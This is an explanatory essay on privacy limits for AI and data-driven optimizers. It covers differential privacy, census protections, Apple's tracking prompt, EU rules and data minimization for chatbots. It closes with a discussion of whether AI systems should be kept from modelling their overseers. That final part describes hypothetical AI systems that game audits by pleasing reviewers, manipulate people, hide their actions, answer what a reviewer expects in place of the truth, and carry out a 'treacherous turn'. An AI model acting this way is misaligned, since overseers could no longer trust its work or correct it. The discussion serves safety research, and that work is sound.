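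The noise matters more when groups are small. In a group of 45 customers, one sale changes the sales rate by 2.2 percentage points, and an ε of 0.1 would add an average error of 22 points. A strict guarantee can therefore stop a lender from learning how small groups respond to its messages, which it would need to know for fine-grained targeting. The lender can still find the pitch that works on most people.

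What an optimizer learns about large groups can help it target individuals, even under differential privacy. Kifer and colleagues note in their 2020 guidelines that a differentially private analysis could reveal how Facebook likes correlate with political views or sexual orientation. Anyone could then use those correlations to guess the views of a user whose likes are public.

Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* that the law should make the same distinction. They propose that rules on anonymous data treat an output as unrelated to a person if her data can change it only slightly, and they explicitly leave facts about the population unprotected. Under such a rule, a lender's model of what sells loans could count as anonymous if the lender trained it with a small enough ε. The rule makes sense for protecting confidentiality,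 but it would do little to limit the lender's power.

### Why a private answer can't be a personal one

The definition covers every output, including what a system says to the person whose data it used. Suppose a chatbot has to satisfy an ε of 0.1 in everything it says, and it offers quick money to half of the customers who worry about monthly bills. It could make the same offer to at most about 55% of the customers who need cash at once. This rule would prevent nearly all exploitation of individual data, but also nearly all useful personalization. A navigation app under the same rule couldn't direct a driver to her destination, because it would have to give almost the same directions whatever address she entered.

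Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2012) encountered this problem in *Mechanism Design in Large Games* while designing a system that recommends actions to many people at once. In one example, a crowd must choose between the beach and the mountains. Everyone has a favourite but also enjoys company. A coordinator asks for their preferences and sends everyone to the beach if beach lovers are in the minority, and otherwise to the mountains. When mountain lovers have a bare majority, any one of them could get everyone else sent to the mountains by refusing to take part.

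The coordinator could prevent this by making sure that one person's report has little effect on the advice given to others. But the advice to each person still has to suit her own preferences, which ordinary differential privacy rules out. Kearns and colleagues therefore defined joint differential privacy, which requires for every person *i*:

Pr[*M*(*D*)₋ᵢ ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′)₋ᵢ ∈ *S*]

Here *D* and *D*′ differ only in person *i*'s data, and *M*(*D*)₋ᵢ is the set of outputs that go to everyone except her. Her own output can depend on her data in any way. Other people can learn little about her from their outputs, even if they all pool them.

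This guarantee would suit a navigation app, but it hides a person's data only from other users, not from the system serving her. A lender could satisfy it by training one shared model with differential privacy and then letting the model read each customer's file while talking to that customer. On the 29th, the chatbot could still contact the man with two overdue credit cards and offer him exactly what he owes. In the two-message example, the lender would keep almost all of the 1.6 points it gains from perfect information.

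The guarantee would stop the lender from making much use of what the man's friends and relatives reveal about him. If his brother posted about lending him money, the post could barely affect what the chatbot says to the man, because the guarantee allows the brother's data only a slight effect on anyone else's output.

### Groups and repeated questions

Protection weakens when several people's records reveal the same fact. If an algorithm satisfies ε for one person, it satisfies *k*ε for a group of *k* people. With an ε of 0.1, nine friends' posts about a man could make an event about 2.5 times as likely, and a hundred people's posts could make it 22,000 times as likely. A secret is therefore fairly safe only if few records contain it. DNA is a difficult case, because a person's genome reveals information about close relatives.

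Differential privacy protects an AI system's overseers in the same limited way. If thousands of people rate a chatbot's replies, its developers could use differential privacy in training to hide any one rater's habits, but the chatbot could still learn to exploit a weakness that most of the raters share.

Repeated use also weakens the guarantee, since the values of ε from separate analyses add up. If a company publishes statistics every week with an ε of 0.1, the total after a year is at most 5.2, which allows a factor of about 180. More careful accounting often gives a lower total.

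The coin-toss survey shows why the total matters. If the lender asks a customer the same question nine times and she tosses new coins each time, the answer she gives most often will be true 95% of the time. The information is then worth 1.37 points to the lender with two messages, compared with 0.45 for a single answer. She can prevent this by repeating her first answer each time.

An organisation that uses differential privacy therefore has to limit the total privacy loss it will allow, called a privacy budget, and stop releasing results once it reaches that limit. In their 2020 guidelines, Kifer and colleagues describe why it is difficult to share a budget among many research groups. A single shared budget is safest but may run out quickly. If each group has its own budget, the protection depends partly on contracts that forbid the groups from pooling their results.

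The guarantee also depends on what a stated ε covers. When Facebook gave researchers data on the links its users had shared and clicked, it protected each action separately, not each person. With an ε of 0.001 per action, a user with 1,000 actions gets protection similar to an ε of 1, and a user with 3,000 gets weaker protection, similar to an ε of 3. Facebook chose its setting to protect 99% of users well. A betting company that protected each bet separately would give the weakest protection to the customers who place the most bets.

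### The values organisations choose

Google's VaultGemma, a small language model, appears to have strong formal privacy protection. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report an ε of at most 2 for all of its training. A second parameter, δ, is the small probability that the protection is weaker than the ε bound, and it is about one in nine billion for this model.

But this guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not one person. Someone who appears in 50 sequences has a combined ε of 100, which is effectively no limit. The training data could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately.

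The protection did work against a simpler threat. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data, and it never continued with the next 50, even approximately. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had memorized some passages.

VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models of its size from five years earlier. On one trivia test, it answered 11% of the questions correctly, compared with 40% for a Gemma 3 model of the same size. It may not have learned facts that appear in only a few documents, since the noise hides those just as it hides personal details. Common patterns in how people argue, flatter and complain appear in millions of documents, so the noise would hide them much less.

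The 2020 US Census used a far higher ε. Four early test versions of its data each had a total ε of 4.5, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget* (2021). The total rose to 12.2 in the next version. That June, the Census Bureau (2021) announced that it had raised the total to 19.61 for the data used to redraw voting districts, after data users asked for more accuracy. An ε of 19.61 allows a factor of about 330 million. News Center Maine quoted the demographer Steven Ruggles as saying, "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless."

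Ruggles is right that the overall guarantee is almost meaningless at this level, but the noise itself still made attacks harder. Abowd and Hawes, who worked at the bureau, describe a simulated attack on the 2010 census, which had protected people by swapping some households between areas. The bureau reconstructed individual records from only a small part of the published tables. About 92% of the reconstructed records matched the confidential ones on location, sex, age, race and ethnicity.

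It then tested how many people an attacker could identify with an accurate list to match against.

| Protection of the 2010 data | People correctly identified | Average error in a county's number of children |
|---|---|---|
| Original swapping | 75.5% | 0 |
| More extensive swapping | 46.6% | 256 |
| Differential privacy | 27.4% | 10 |

The noise can help this much despite a large ε because ε describes the worst case over everything published, while a real attacker wants particular facts. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues show that the guarantee for one kind of inference can be much stronger than you would expect from the overall ε.

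Some of the remaining matches probably resemble the smoking example. The attacker's matches against the differentially private data were right 62% of the time overall, but only 24% of the time for people who had a unique combination of characteristics in their census block and whose race was not the most common one there. Someone who knows a neighbourhood can easily guess the race of a typical resident, whether or not that resident filled in the census.

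In June 2026 the US government abandoned the method. An order in the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) states that noise infusion "shall not be used for any statistical product" of the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says critics thought noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The bureau will instead group or round figures and, as a last resort, withhold them. Its leaders interpret the ban as covering both differential privacy and swapping, according to The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026). Data already published from the 2020 census will not change.

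Grouping does not protect people who appear in more than one release. In an example from Fioretto and colleagues, an employer and a credit adviser each publish a table that hides a woman, Marcia, among four people of similar age and postcode. Only one credit score appears in both groups, so anyone who knows she is in both tables can tell it is hers. To avoid this, the bureau may have to publish much less about small areas.

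The order has already delayed some statistics. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in September about the indefinite delay of new results from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey of households. The signatories included pediatricians, counties and Claritas, a company that sells consumer profiles to marketers. If public statistics were coarser, all of them would know less about the population, though marketers can also learn from their own customers' data.

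## What happened where personal data was actually restricted?

Laws and companies have cut advertisers off from personal data several times since the early 2000s. These cases can show how far an optimizer makes up for such a loss when it has months to look for other data or methods, which experiments on single messages can't.

### Europe's first limits on tracking

A 2002 EU directive made it harder for websites to follow people from page to page. Sites had to give users clear information about cookies, the small files that identify a returning browser. They also could no longer secretly use "web bugs", invisible one-pixel images that report which pages someone opens. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain put the directive into law between December 2003 and June 2004.

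*Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) measured the effect of privacy regulation on banner advertisements, using surveys from 9,596 campaigns in ten countries. In each campaign, a research firm randomly showed members of the target audience either the advertisement or a placebo, usually an advertisement for a nonprofit. It then asked both groups whether they were likely to buy the product.

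| | Likely to buy after the placebo | Likely to buy after the advertisement | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, before the laws | 37.7% | 40.7% | 3.0 |
| Europe, after | 37.5% | 37.7% | 0.2 |
| Other countries, before | 34.6% | 36.2% | 1.6 |
| Other countries, after | 36.8% | 38.6% | 1.7 |

After allowing for differences between campaigns and audiences, Goldfarb and Tucker estimated that the advertisements in Europe lost about 65% of their effect. The estimate is rough, with a margin of error running from about an eighth of the effect to all of it.

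Europeans responded to banner advertisements as much as before on websites outside Europe, which the laws didn't cover, while people from other countries responded less on European sites. This suggests that the laws, rather than Europeans growing tired of the advertisements, caused the decline.

The placebo group's interest in the products hardly changed, so advertisers were still reaching people about as likely to buy as before, but they had become worse at finding people an advertisement could persuade.

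News sites lost more than travel or parenting sites, where the page a visitor chooses already reveals what she may want to buy. Large and interactive advertisements lost less than small, plain ones, so a privacy law gives advertisers a reason to make their advertisements more intrusive.

### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before reading the identifier that lets companies follow a person across other companies' apps and websites. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which only 17% of users had agreed by March 2022.

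Aridor, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms*, studied how this affected online shops that advertised with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Click rates fell by 37% for the advertisements that depended most on tracking. Shops moved some of their spending to Google, but the revenue of those that had relied heavily on Meta still fell by 8% to 40% relative to the others. The range comes from different estimation methods, and an earlier draft gave a single figure of 37%. Smaller shops bore most of the loss. Some of the missing sales may have gone to shops that relied less on Meta, so these figures don't show how much less people bought overall.

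A randomized experiment measured the data's value more cleanly. Meta normally gets records of who has bought a product from retailers' websites and apps, and uses them to decide who sees the advertisement next. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) had Meta run a small part of campaigns from more than 70,000 advertisers without these records. For that part, Meta looked for people who were likely to click, which it can observe on its own apps. The researchers also withheld both versions from some users at random, so they could count only the customers who bought because of the advertisements.

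Without the purchase records, the median cost of winning a customer rose by 31%, from $38.16 to $49.93. About 90% of campaigns did worse, and small advertisers lost more than large ones.

An advertiser therefore kept about three quarters of its results after losing data the industry considers highly valuable. This is partly because Meta could still use everything people did on Facebook and Instagram, so the 31% measures the value of one source of data to a company with many others. The experiment also changed one advertiser's campaign at a time. If every advertiser lost the data at once, the price of advertising might fall, which would offset some of the loss, and platforms would have more reason to develop substitutes.

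Two of the four researchers worked at Meta, which has an interest in showing that tracking helps small businesses, though the company had no right to block the results. The researchers also found that using the purchase records brought in more long-term customers per dollar. Buyers may have been happier with what they bought, or later advertisements may have kept bringing them back.

Websites that sell advertising space lose money too, but among them the larger ones lose more. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* reports that tracking is worth most to large sites with general content and least to smaller or specialist ones. It also reports that most of the value comes from an identifier for each user, while a browsing history, which most users find intrusive, adds little. A ban on collecting browsing histories would therefore cost publishers little. It might not limit advertisers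 much either, if they could use the identifier to look up their own records on the person.

How much data a prompt withholds also depends on its wording. German regulators found that Apple's rules gave its own apps more favourable consent prompts than other companies' apps got, according to Reuters' *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026). Tsai (2026), in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, quotes a commentator who noticed that Apple put the refusal button at the top of the tracking prompt but at the bottom of the prompt for its own advertising.

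In August 2026 Apple agreed to remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording" from its tracking prompt in Germany, and to give apps more room to argue for personalized advertising. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects consent requests to become longer and more complicated. If more people then agree, advertisers will get back some of the data without any change in privacy law.

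### Less fraud

Apple's prompt covered iPhones but not Android phones, so Bian and colleagues compared American zip codes with different shares of iPhone users. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, complaints to the federal consumer finance regulator fell by an extra 6.1% after Apple introduced the prompt. Before then, complaints had followed similar trends in areas with many and few iPhones.

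The fall was concentrated in frauds that depend on personal data, such as identity theft and account takeovers. Complaints about mortgages and student loans changed little. On dark web markets, prices for financial data and data from mobile phones rose, as one would expect if the supply had shrunk.

In 2017 the United States repealed a rule, not yet in force, that would have required internet providers to get customers' consent before sharing sensitive data. The repeal led to more fraud in areas whose providers had poor data protection practices.

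iPhone owners differ from other people in many ways, and the pandemic was disrupting ordinary life in 2021, so the 6.1% may include other influences. But it would be an odd coincidence if those influences had reduced only the kinds of fraud that need personal data.

Bian and colleagues estimate that the prompt saved Americans about $274 million a year in fraud losses, or about 2% of the nearly $12.5 billion in losses reported in 2024. Fraudsters can still use data that leaked years ago, and many of their tricks work on people they know nothing about.

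### Political advertising in the EU

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 has limited the use of personal data in online political advertising since 10 October 2025. A campaign may use people's personal data to target them only if they provided it themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Even then, the campaign can't profile them using sensitive data, such as their ethnicity, religion, health or political opinions. It also can't target anyone it knows to be at least a year below voting age.

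The ban on using political opinions probably matters most, given how much Tappin and colleagues' campaigns gained from knowing a single fact about people, such as their party. The consent requirement may keep most other personal data from campaigns, if people are as reluctant to agree as iPhone users were. But a campaign can still test its messages and show the best one to everyone.

Google responded in November 2024 by announcing that it would stop selling political advertisements in the EU before the rules applied. Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. Politicians can still post on Meta's platforms for free, and Meta's software still uses data about each user to determine who sees those posts.

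The two companies' withdrawal makes it much harder to measure the effects of the limits on targeting. Campaigns lost both targeted and untargeted advertisements on these platforms, so either loss could explain a later change in turnout or votes. The withdrawal may also hurt new parties more than established ones, which already have followers and press coverage. A better test would need a large platform that still sold political advertisements and let researchers compare campaigns with and without personal data.

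### How much does an AI assistant need to know?

Advertisers lost money when they lost data, but a person asking a chatbot for help may lose almost nothing by sharing less. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, tested this on 315 real messages, each containing at least three kinds of personal detail. They first deleted as many details as possible. If this made the answer worse, they gradually restored details, first in a vaguer form ("a city in the U.S." for "New York") and then in full, until another model judged the answer as good as the one to the original message. The table shows how much personal detail several models didn't need.

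| Model | Deleted | Made vaguer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

In general, the more capable models needed fewer details. GPT-5 could do without 97% of the details in multiple-choice questions in medicine and law. This is partly because many details, such as the names in a letter, don't affect the substance of an answer. The researchers' program put the real details back afterwards.

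The deleted details were also hard to recover. Other models that tried to guess them from the rest of the message got at most 8% right, compared with up to 15% for details that had only been made vaguer. These messages look much safer than the cleaned-up Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues tested. However, the models in Zhou and colleagues' test saw only one message and had to recover the original wording. An assistant that sees hundreds of messages from the same person has far more information to guess from.

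When models had to pick the minimum personal information in one step, they usually kept more than GPT-5 needed, often making a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it. A chatbot that chooses what information to request from its users may therefore request too much.

The minimum also depends on the purpose of the answer. A lender's chatbot can explain early repayment charges without knowing that a customer dreads asking his brother for money. If the chatbot's purpose were to sell him another loan, that fact might count as necessary under the same procedure.

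### Recommendations from a shorter history

Recommendation systems are a harder case because their purpose is to suit each person's taste. In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) hid most of some users' film ratings from two standard recommendation methods. With a user's full history, the more accurate method had a typical error of 0.818 when predicting ratings on a scale from 0.5 to 5. With 15 of the user's ratings, chosen at random, the error was 0.828. With a single rating, which meant withholding 99% of the data, it was 0.876, only 7% higher than with the full history.

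The method worked with so little data because it still had the complete ratings of 70% of the users. Those ratings showed which films people in general liked and which tastes tended to go together, so one person's history added little.

The average loss was small, but some people had large losses. Biega and colleagues tried to predict which users these would be from traits such as how many films they had rated and how varied the genres were. For the less accurate of the two methods, these traits explained at most about 10% of the variation in losses. Losses varied most among people with short histories and people whose tastes were unlike other users'.

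In the paper's data, the largest losses tended to fall on users whose recommendations had been most accurate, even though the paper suggests that people the system already served badly lose the most. Chance may explain part of this pattern, because predictions that happened to be unusually good have more room to get worse.

Because the losses are uneven, a company that has to maintain quality only on average can delete most of its data, but one that has to maintain it for every user must keep much more. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, therefore looked for the smallest part of each person's history that would preserve a chosen level of quality. With a leading recommendation method, they could delete between a third and a half of the data if they accepted a 2% loss of quality, but only about 2% of the data if they accepted no loss.

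So whether half of someone's viewing history is "necessary" can depend on whether the target is 98% or 100% quality. Data protection law doesn't set that target, and a company that sets its own can justify keeping nearly everything. Leysen and colleagues' method also needs the full history to identify the unnecessary part, so a company can use it to decide what to delete but not what to avoid collecting.

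### Protection that needs personal data

Some safety measures require companies to know more about their users. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT users are under 18, using signals such as how old the account is, what time of day the person is active and what age they have given. Accounts that seem to belong to minors get stricter limits on content such as sexual role play and graphic violence. An adult mistaken for a minor can regain full access by providing additional data, in the form of a selfie, to an identity-checking company.

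Detecting a crisis is harder because few users are in one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 135 who are at risk and about 1,000 who aren't.

Records of past conversations might help tell them apart. But, like a betting company's records, they could also help a chatbot find people to exploit, so limiting how they are used may work better than deleting them.

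A lender also needs sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check whether it discriminates. Even if it deletes every mention of ethnicity from its files, its model may still treat one group worse by relying on postcodes, which differ between groups.

Such a check needs much less data than age or crisis detection, because it measures groups and can use a sample. About 1,600 people from each of two groups would usually be enough to detect a gap of 5 percentage points in loan approval rates. The lender can also keep the sampled people's answers away from the chatbot that sells the loans.

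The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk AI systems, including most that judge people's creditworthiness, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymous data, wouldn't work. They must also limit who has access, keep the data from other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

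### The law on data minimization

Data minimization is a general principle of EU data protection law. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would keep that principle but loosen some of the rules around it. It would confirm that companies can rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data, subject to safeguards. It would also extend the AI Act's allowance for bias checks beyond high-risk systems.

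The proposal also addressed which data the law covers. Information about a person would not count as personal data for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying her. AI makes this test unstable, because a company's records could be anonymous one year and personal data the next if it bought a model better at identifying the people in them.

In the United States, many state privacy laws let a company collect what it needs for the purposes it has disclosed, so it can often justify collecting more by disclosing more purposes. Maryland's stricter Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to companies' handling of data since April 2026, limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the customer has asked for. A furniture shop can ask for a customer's address to deliver a sofa, but it would struggle to argue that it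 needs her browsing history to do so.

Maryland allows companies to collect sensitive data, such as facts about someone's health or religion, only when strictly necessary, and they can't sell it even if the customer agrees. The act also bans targeted advertising to anyone a company knows, or should know, is under 18. But it exempts financial institutions covered by the federal financial privacy law, so a Maryland lender could probably keep using its customers' overdue bills to time its offers.

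## Should an AI system be kept from modelling the people who oversee it?

Knowledge about the people who check its work could help an AI system get bad work approved. Privacy laws, which limit what companies know about their customers, don't restrict this knowledge. The main case for building AI systems without it appears in *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar, then at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They did not consider their arguments decisive, and they wanted work on such systems to complement the many projects on systems that do model people.

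### An audit of a transit system

In the main example, a city asks a very capable AI system to design its public transport. Engineers first run the system on data from made-up cities, some of them quite strange. It produces sensible-looking designs, with supporting arguments and figures. The city then has to decide whether to trust the system with the real data and build what it proposes.

Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far engineers trust a design that looks good should depend on whether the system that produced it has a human model. If the system knows about transport but not about human judgement, a design that looks good probably is good, because nothing steered the system toward designs that only look good. If it can also predict what people approve of, it may have searched for designs that people will like, and bad designs that look good may be easier to find than good ones. The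 engineers would struggle to tell the two apart, because they would be using the same judgement the system has learned to satisfy.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose one design in ten is good, and 90% of good designs look good to the auditors. Suppose also that 10% of bad designs look good to them if the system has no model of the auditors, and 80% if it can predict what will please them. The table applies these rates to 1,000 designs.

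| | No model of the auditors | Knows how to please them |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that pass | 90 | 90 |
| Bad designs that pass | 90 | 720 |
| Chance that a passing design is good | 50% | 11% |

The auditors' verdict provides 0.21 bits of information about a design's quality when the system has no model of them, but only 0.005 bits when it does, even though they are equally careful in both cases. A design picked without any audit would be good 10% of the time, and auditing a system that knows how to please its auditors barely improves on that.

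The value of an audit depends on how much more often good designs pass than bad ones:

odds after the audit = odds before × (share of good designs that pass / share of bad designs that pass)

In the example, the ratio in brackets falls from 9 to 1.125. A system that models people might make up for this by producing good designs more often, because understanding people could also help it design for passengers. But about 47% of its designs would have to be good, instead of 10%, for a passing design to again be 50% likely to be good.

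Rohin Shah, whose doctoral research was on AI systems that learn to help people without knowing at first what those people want, replied that weaker audits matter far less than building the system well. The formula supports this when good designs are common. If nine designs in ten are good, a passing design is good 99% of the time when the system has no model of the auditors, and still 91% of the time when it knows how to please them.

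Removing human models would not make the audit completely independent. When auditors reject a design, engineers adjust the system and try again, and after many rounds they may end up with a system whose flaws the auditors can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker than that of a human model, because it occurs only when people reject a design, while a system with a human model can use the model throughout its search. They compare the problem to an exam, where a student's score is better evidence of what she knows if she studied the subject than if she practised only on past papers.

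The transit example also shows how hard it is to leave out information about people. A good bus network depends on where people live, how far they will walk and how long they will wait. Shah points out that any system whose designs satisfy human preferences must have some information about those preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant agree that it seems difficult to specify the transit task without modelling people at all, and add that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever wrote them.

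But a system could learn how far passengers will walk to a bus stop without learning which flaws the transport engineers who audit its designs tend to overlook, and only knowing what the engineers overlook would raise the pass rate of bad designs in the calculation. The audit argument therefore supports withholding information about auditors more strongly than withholding information about people in general.

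### Mistakes by the developers

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that developers will make ordinary programming mistakes. A bug can change how a system's behaviour depends on what it knows, and they expect the worst results when that knowledge concerns what people value. For example, a developer might accidentally reverse the sign of the system's goal. A system meant to solve puzzles would then merely be useless, because it would avoid solving them, but one meant to give people what they value most would give them what they value least.

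Shah doubts that developers will build AI by writing down a goal they can never correct and plugging it into a general-purpose optimizer. He also rejects the related argument that a system which cares about human values gives criminals or rival systems something to threaten. A system that does not share people's values would avoid this problem, but Shah would rather have one that shares them and can be threatened.

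He did accept the argument about manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A model of people's mistakes can help a system warn them or exploit them. It can also help a system hide what it is doing and find gaps in its developers' security.

Their two lesser concerns depend on how closely a model resembles a person. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer. And because people pursue goals, a system that predicts them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. They think human models increase this second risk only slightly.

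### Can overseers tell modelling from manipulation?

By 2021 Garrabrant had a different main reason for avoiding human models. Bensinger (2021), in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, published the transcript of a conversation in which the two researchers tried to find the source of their disagreement. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.)

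Garrabrant worried that if a system that models people started manipulating them, its overseers would be unable to tell. This worried him more than the possibility that it would suddenly start. He thought that after twenty years of hard work, researchers might be able to look inside a very intelligent system and see whether it was thinking about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system trying to manipulate someone from one modelling her for a legitimate purpose.

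Suppose a monitoring tool can show only which subject a system is reasoning about. If the system designs batteries, its developers can stop it whenever it starts reasoning about people. But a lender's chatbot has to reason about the customer in every conversation, so the tool would flag every conversation. To be useful, it would have to distinguish planning how to explain the interest rate from planning how to distract the customer from it. The subject alone can't show the difference, because both use the same facts about what the customer understands.

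A strict rule against reasoning about people would also exclude plenty of harmless reasoning. Garrabrant accepts this. He wants a rule that excludes all the dangerous reasoning but allows enough useful reasoning to get humanity through the most dangerous period of AI development.

Shah replied that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its task and much less on whether people provide the feedback. One method they discussed was iterated amplification, in which an AI learns from people who have AI helpers, then serves as a helper in the next round of training. Shah thought this could produce an excellent physics system that knew little about people. A system for sales or marketing would learn a lot about them however its developers trained it.

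Garrabrant then pointed out that people who use such methods usually want to judge a system's reasoning as well as its conclusions. A physics result can be right or wrong regardless of who checks it, but feedback on reasoning reflects what the overseer considers good reasoning, so the system learns about the overseer. Shah agreed and said he had not appreciated this before. He guessed that for physics, such feedback might increase the human information in a system tenfold, a figure he said he had made up. For sales or marketing, he thought it might add only about 1%.

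Developers who want a safe physics system face a dilemma. If they judge only its results, it has to discover how to reason, and its methods may be alien and hard to understand, but judging its reasoning as well teaches it about them. Garrabrant concluded that researchers should work on AI both with and without human models, since the dangers are different in kind and few people were working on the second. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

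Shah also expected the protection to weaken as systems became more capable. He accepted that an AI that knew nothing about people and was only somewhat more intelligent than them would struggle to carry out a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can safely act against its overseers. But a far more capable system with goals of its own might want more resources, study the outside world to get them, and learn about people very quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on an AI's ignorance of people forever.

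Much of their disagreement came from how well they expected oversight to work. Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is still relatively optimistic. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. Someone who shares that optimism has little reason to withhold information about people and make systems less useful, while someone who expects oversight to fail would see that lost usefulness as a much smaller drawback.

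A reader of the transcript proposed a compromise: a system that has unlimited ability in physical tasks but understands people no better than a five-year-old does. Such a system might be able to follow simple requests but not plan an elaborate deception. The reader didn't explain how to stop it from learning more about people, which is the difficulty Shah raised about very capable systems.

### What a system without human models could do

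Shah originally objected, in a comment on the 2019 post, that a system needs a lot of information about people to do what they want. He reasons that picking out the desired behaviour from about a million possible ones would take 20 bits, while a general rule such as "avoid large side effects" provides only a few. The most useful systems will therefore be those that get the most bits about what people want and interpret them correctly, and a system that can do this understands people well enough to model them.

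This objection is strong for tasks like running a household or advising a customer, where success depends on what somebody wants. It is weaker for tasks with goals that people can define completely in advance. For AlphaZero, the rules of chess fully defined winning, and they contain almost no information about people. Shah thought tools with precise mathematical specifications might be an exception, but expected a limit to how useful they could be.

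Competition is another problem. Shah argued that a developer could give up so much usefulness only if it was far ahead of its rivals or there was strong international agreement not to build more dangerous systems. A developer acting alone would also have to use its system to prevent others from building dangerous AI, and the system would have to help without being able to predict how society would respond to its actions.

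In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a possible design for such a system, called "STEM AI". Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't modelling anything else. If this worked, the system could predict how proteins fold or develop nanotechnology while being much less able to trick people than a system with detailed models of human behaviour.

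Hubinger noted that restricting what a system thinks about would not be enough alone, because the system might create another AI that thought about other subjects. Developers would still have to prevent the system from searching for ways to achieve its own goals, or limit it to very short-term ones. He hoped that both would be easier without human models, since modelling people may make a system more likely to act like an agent itself.

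STEM AI also could not help researchers align other AI systems with what people want, because its safety depends on not modelling people. It might even make the world more dangerous by giving people the technology to build more powerful AI without helping them make it safe. Hubinger suggested that it could work on technologies that might help indirectly, such as simulating a human brain on a computer, but he was unsure whether this would be feasible or useful.

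In 2021, Garrabrant wrote that he thought the post he wrote with Kumar had had little influence mainly because it criticised the leading plans for safe AI without offering a viable alternative. He then described an example of a plan, which he called unrealistic, in which an AI that knew only science and engineering would work out how to turn Jupiter into a giant computer. Researchers would use the computer to run a safe method that needed too much computing power to be practical on Earth, such as an enormous simulated network of people consulting one another.

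The plan does show how keeping an AI system ignorant of people could be useful for a limited time. Developers would first use a system without models of humans to get better tools, and would bring human values into AI only once they had a safer way to do it.

Shah also supports a more modest option. Governments and companies could direct AI toward physics, engineering and manufacturing, and away from sales, marketing and recommending content. This wouldn't require a new kind of AI, and it would reduce the incentive for systems to learn to influence people. But companies would have to give up profitable uses of AI, such as the lender's chatbot.

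### Hiding people from a system that answers questions

In 2021, Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, considered a more specific reason to withhold information. Developers can train an AI to answer questions by rewarding answers that people judge to be correct. The AI can earn these rewards by answering honestly or by predicting what a person would say. Both methods produce the same answers except when people are wrong.

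The lender might ask such a system whether a customer understood her loan. The system has detected that she confuses the monthly interest rate with the yearly one, but a reviewer would see only that she wrote "that's fine". Although the honest answer is no, a system that predicted the reviewer's opinion would answer yes, and the reviewer would reward it.

If the system knew nothing about people, predicting them would be harder, and training might lead it to answer honestly instead. Christiano thought this could help in principle, but he expected information about people to leak. Anything people have made reveals something about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Training could still favour a system that used this information to predict human answers over one that answered honestly, because answering honestly might not make use of it.

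The training answers are an even harder leak to stop, because developers can't withhold what the system learns from. Each answer shows how a person would describe a situation that the system already represents in its own way. With enough examples, the system could learn to translate its own picture of the world into the one a person would have, and answer from that.

Christiano also compared the idea to "security through obscurity", which means protecting something by keeping its design secret. The defence depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an AI that keeps getting better at working things out. He preferred methods that would still work if the AI understood both people and its own training. For example, other AI systems could take part in the training, making it too complicated for the AI to predict easily. Developers could make the training harder to predict as the AI improved,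 but they can't make facts about human nature harder to work out. Christiano would reconsider hiding information only if other approaches failed.

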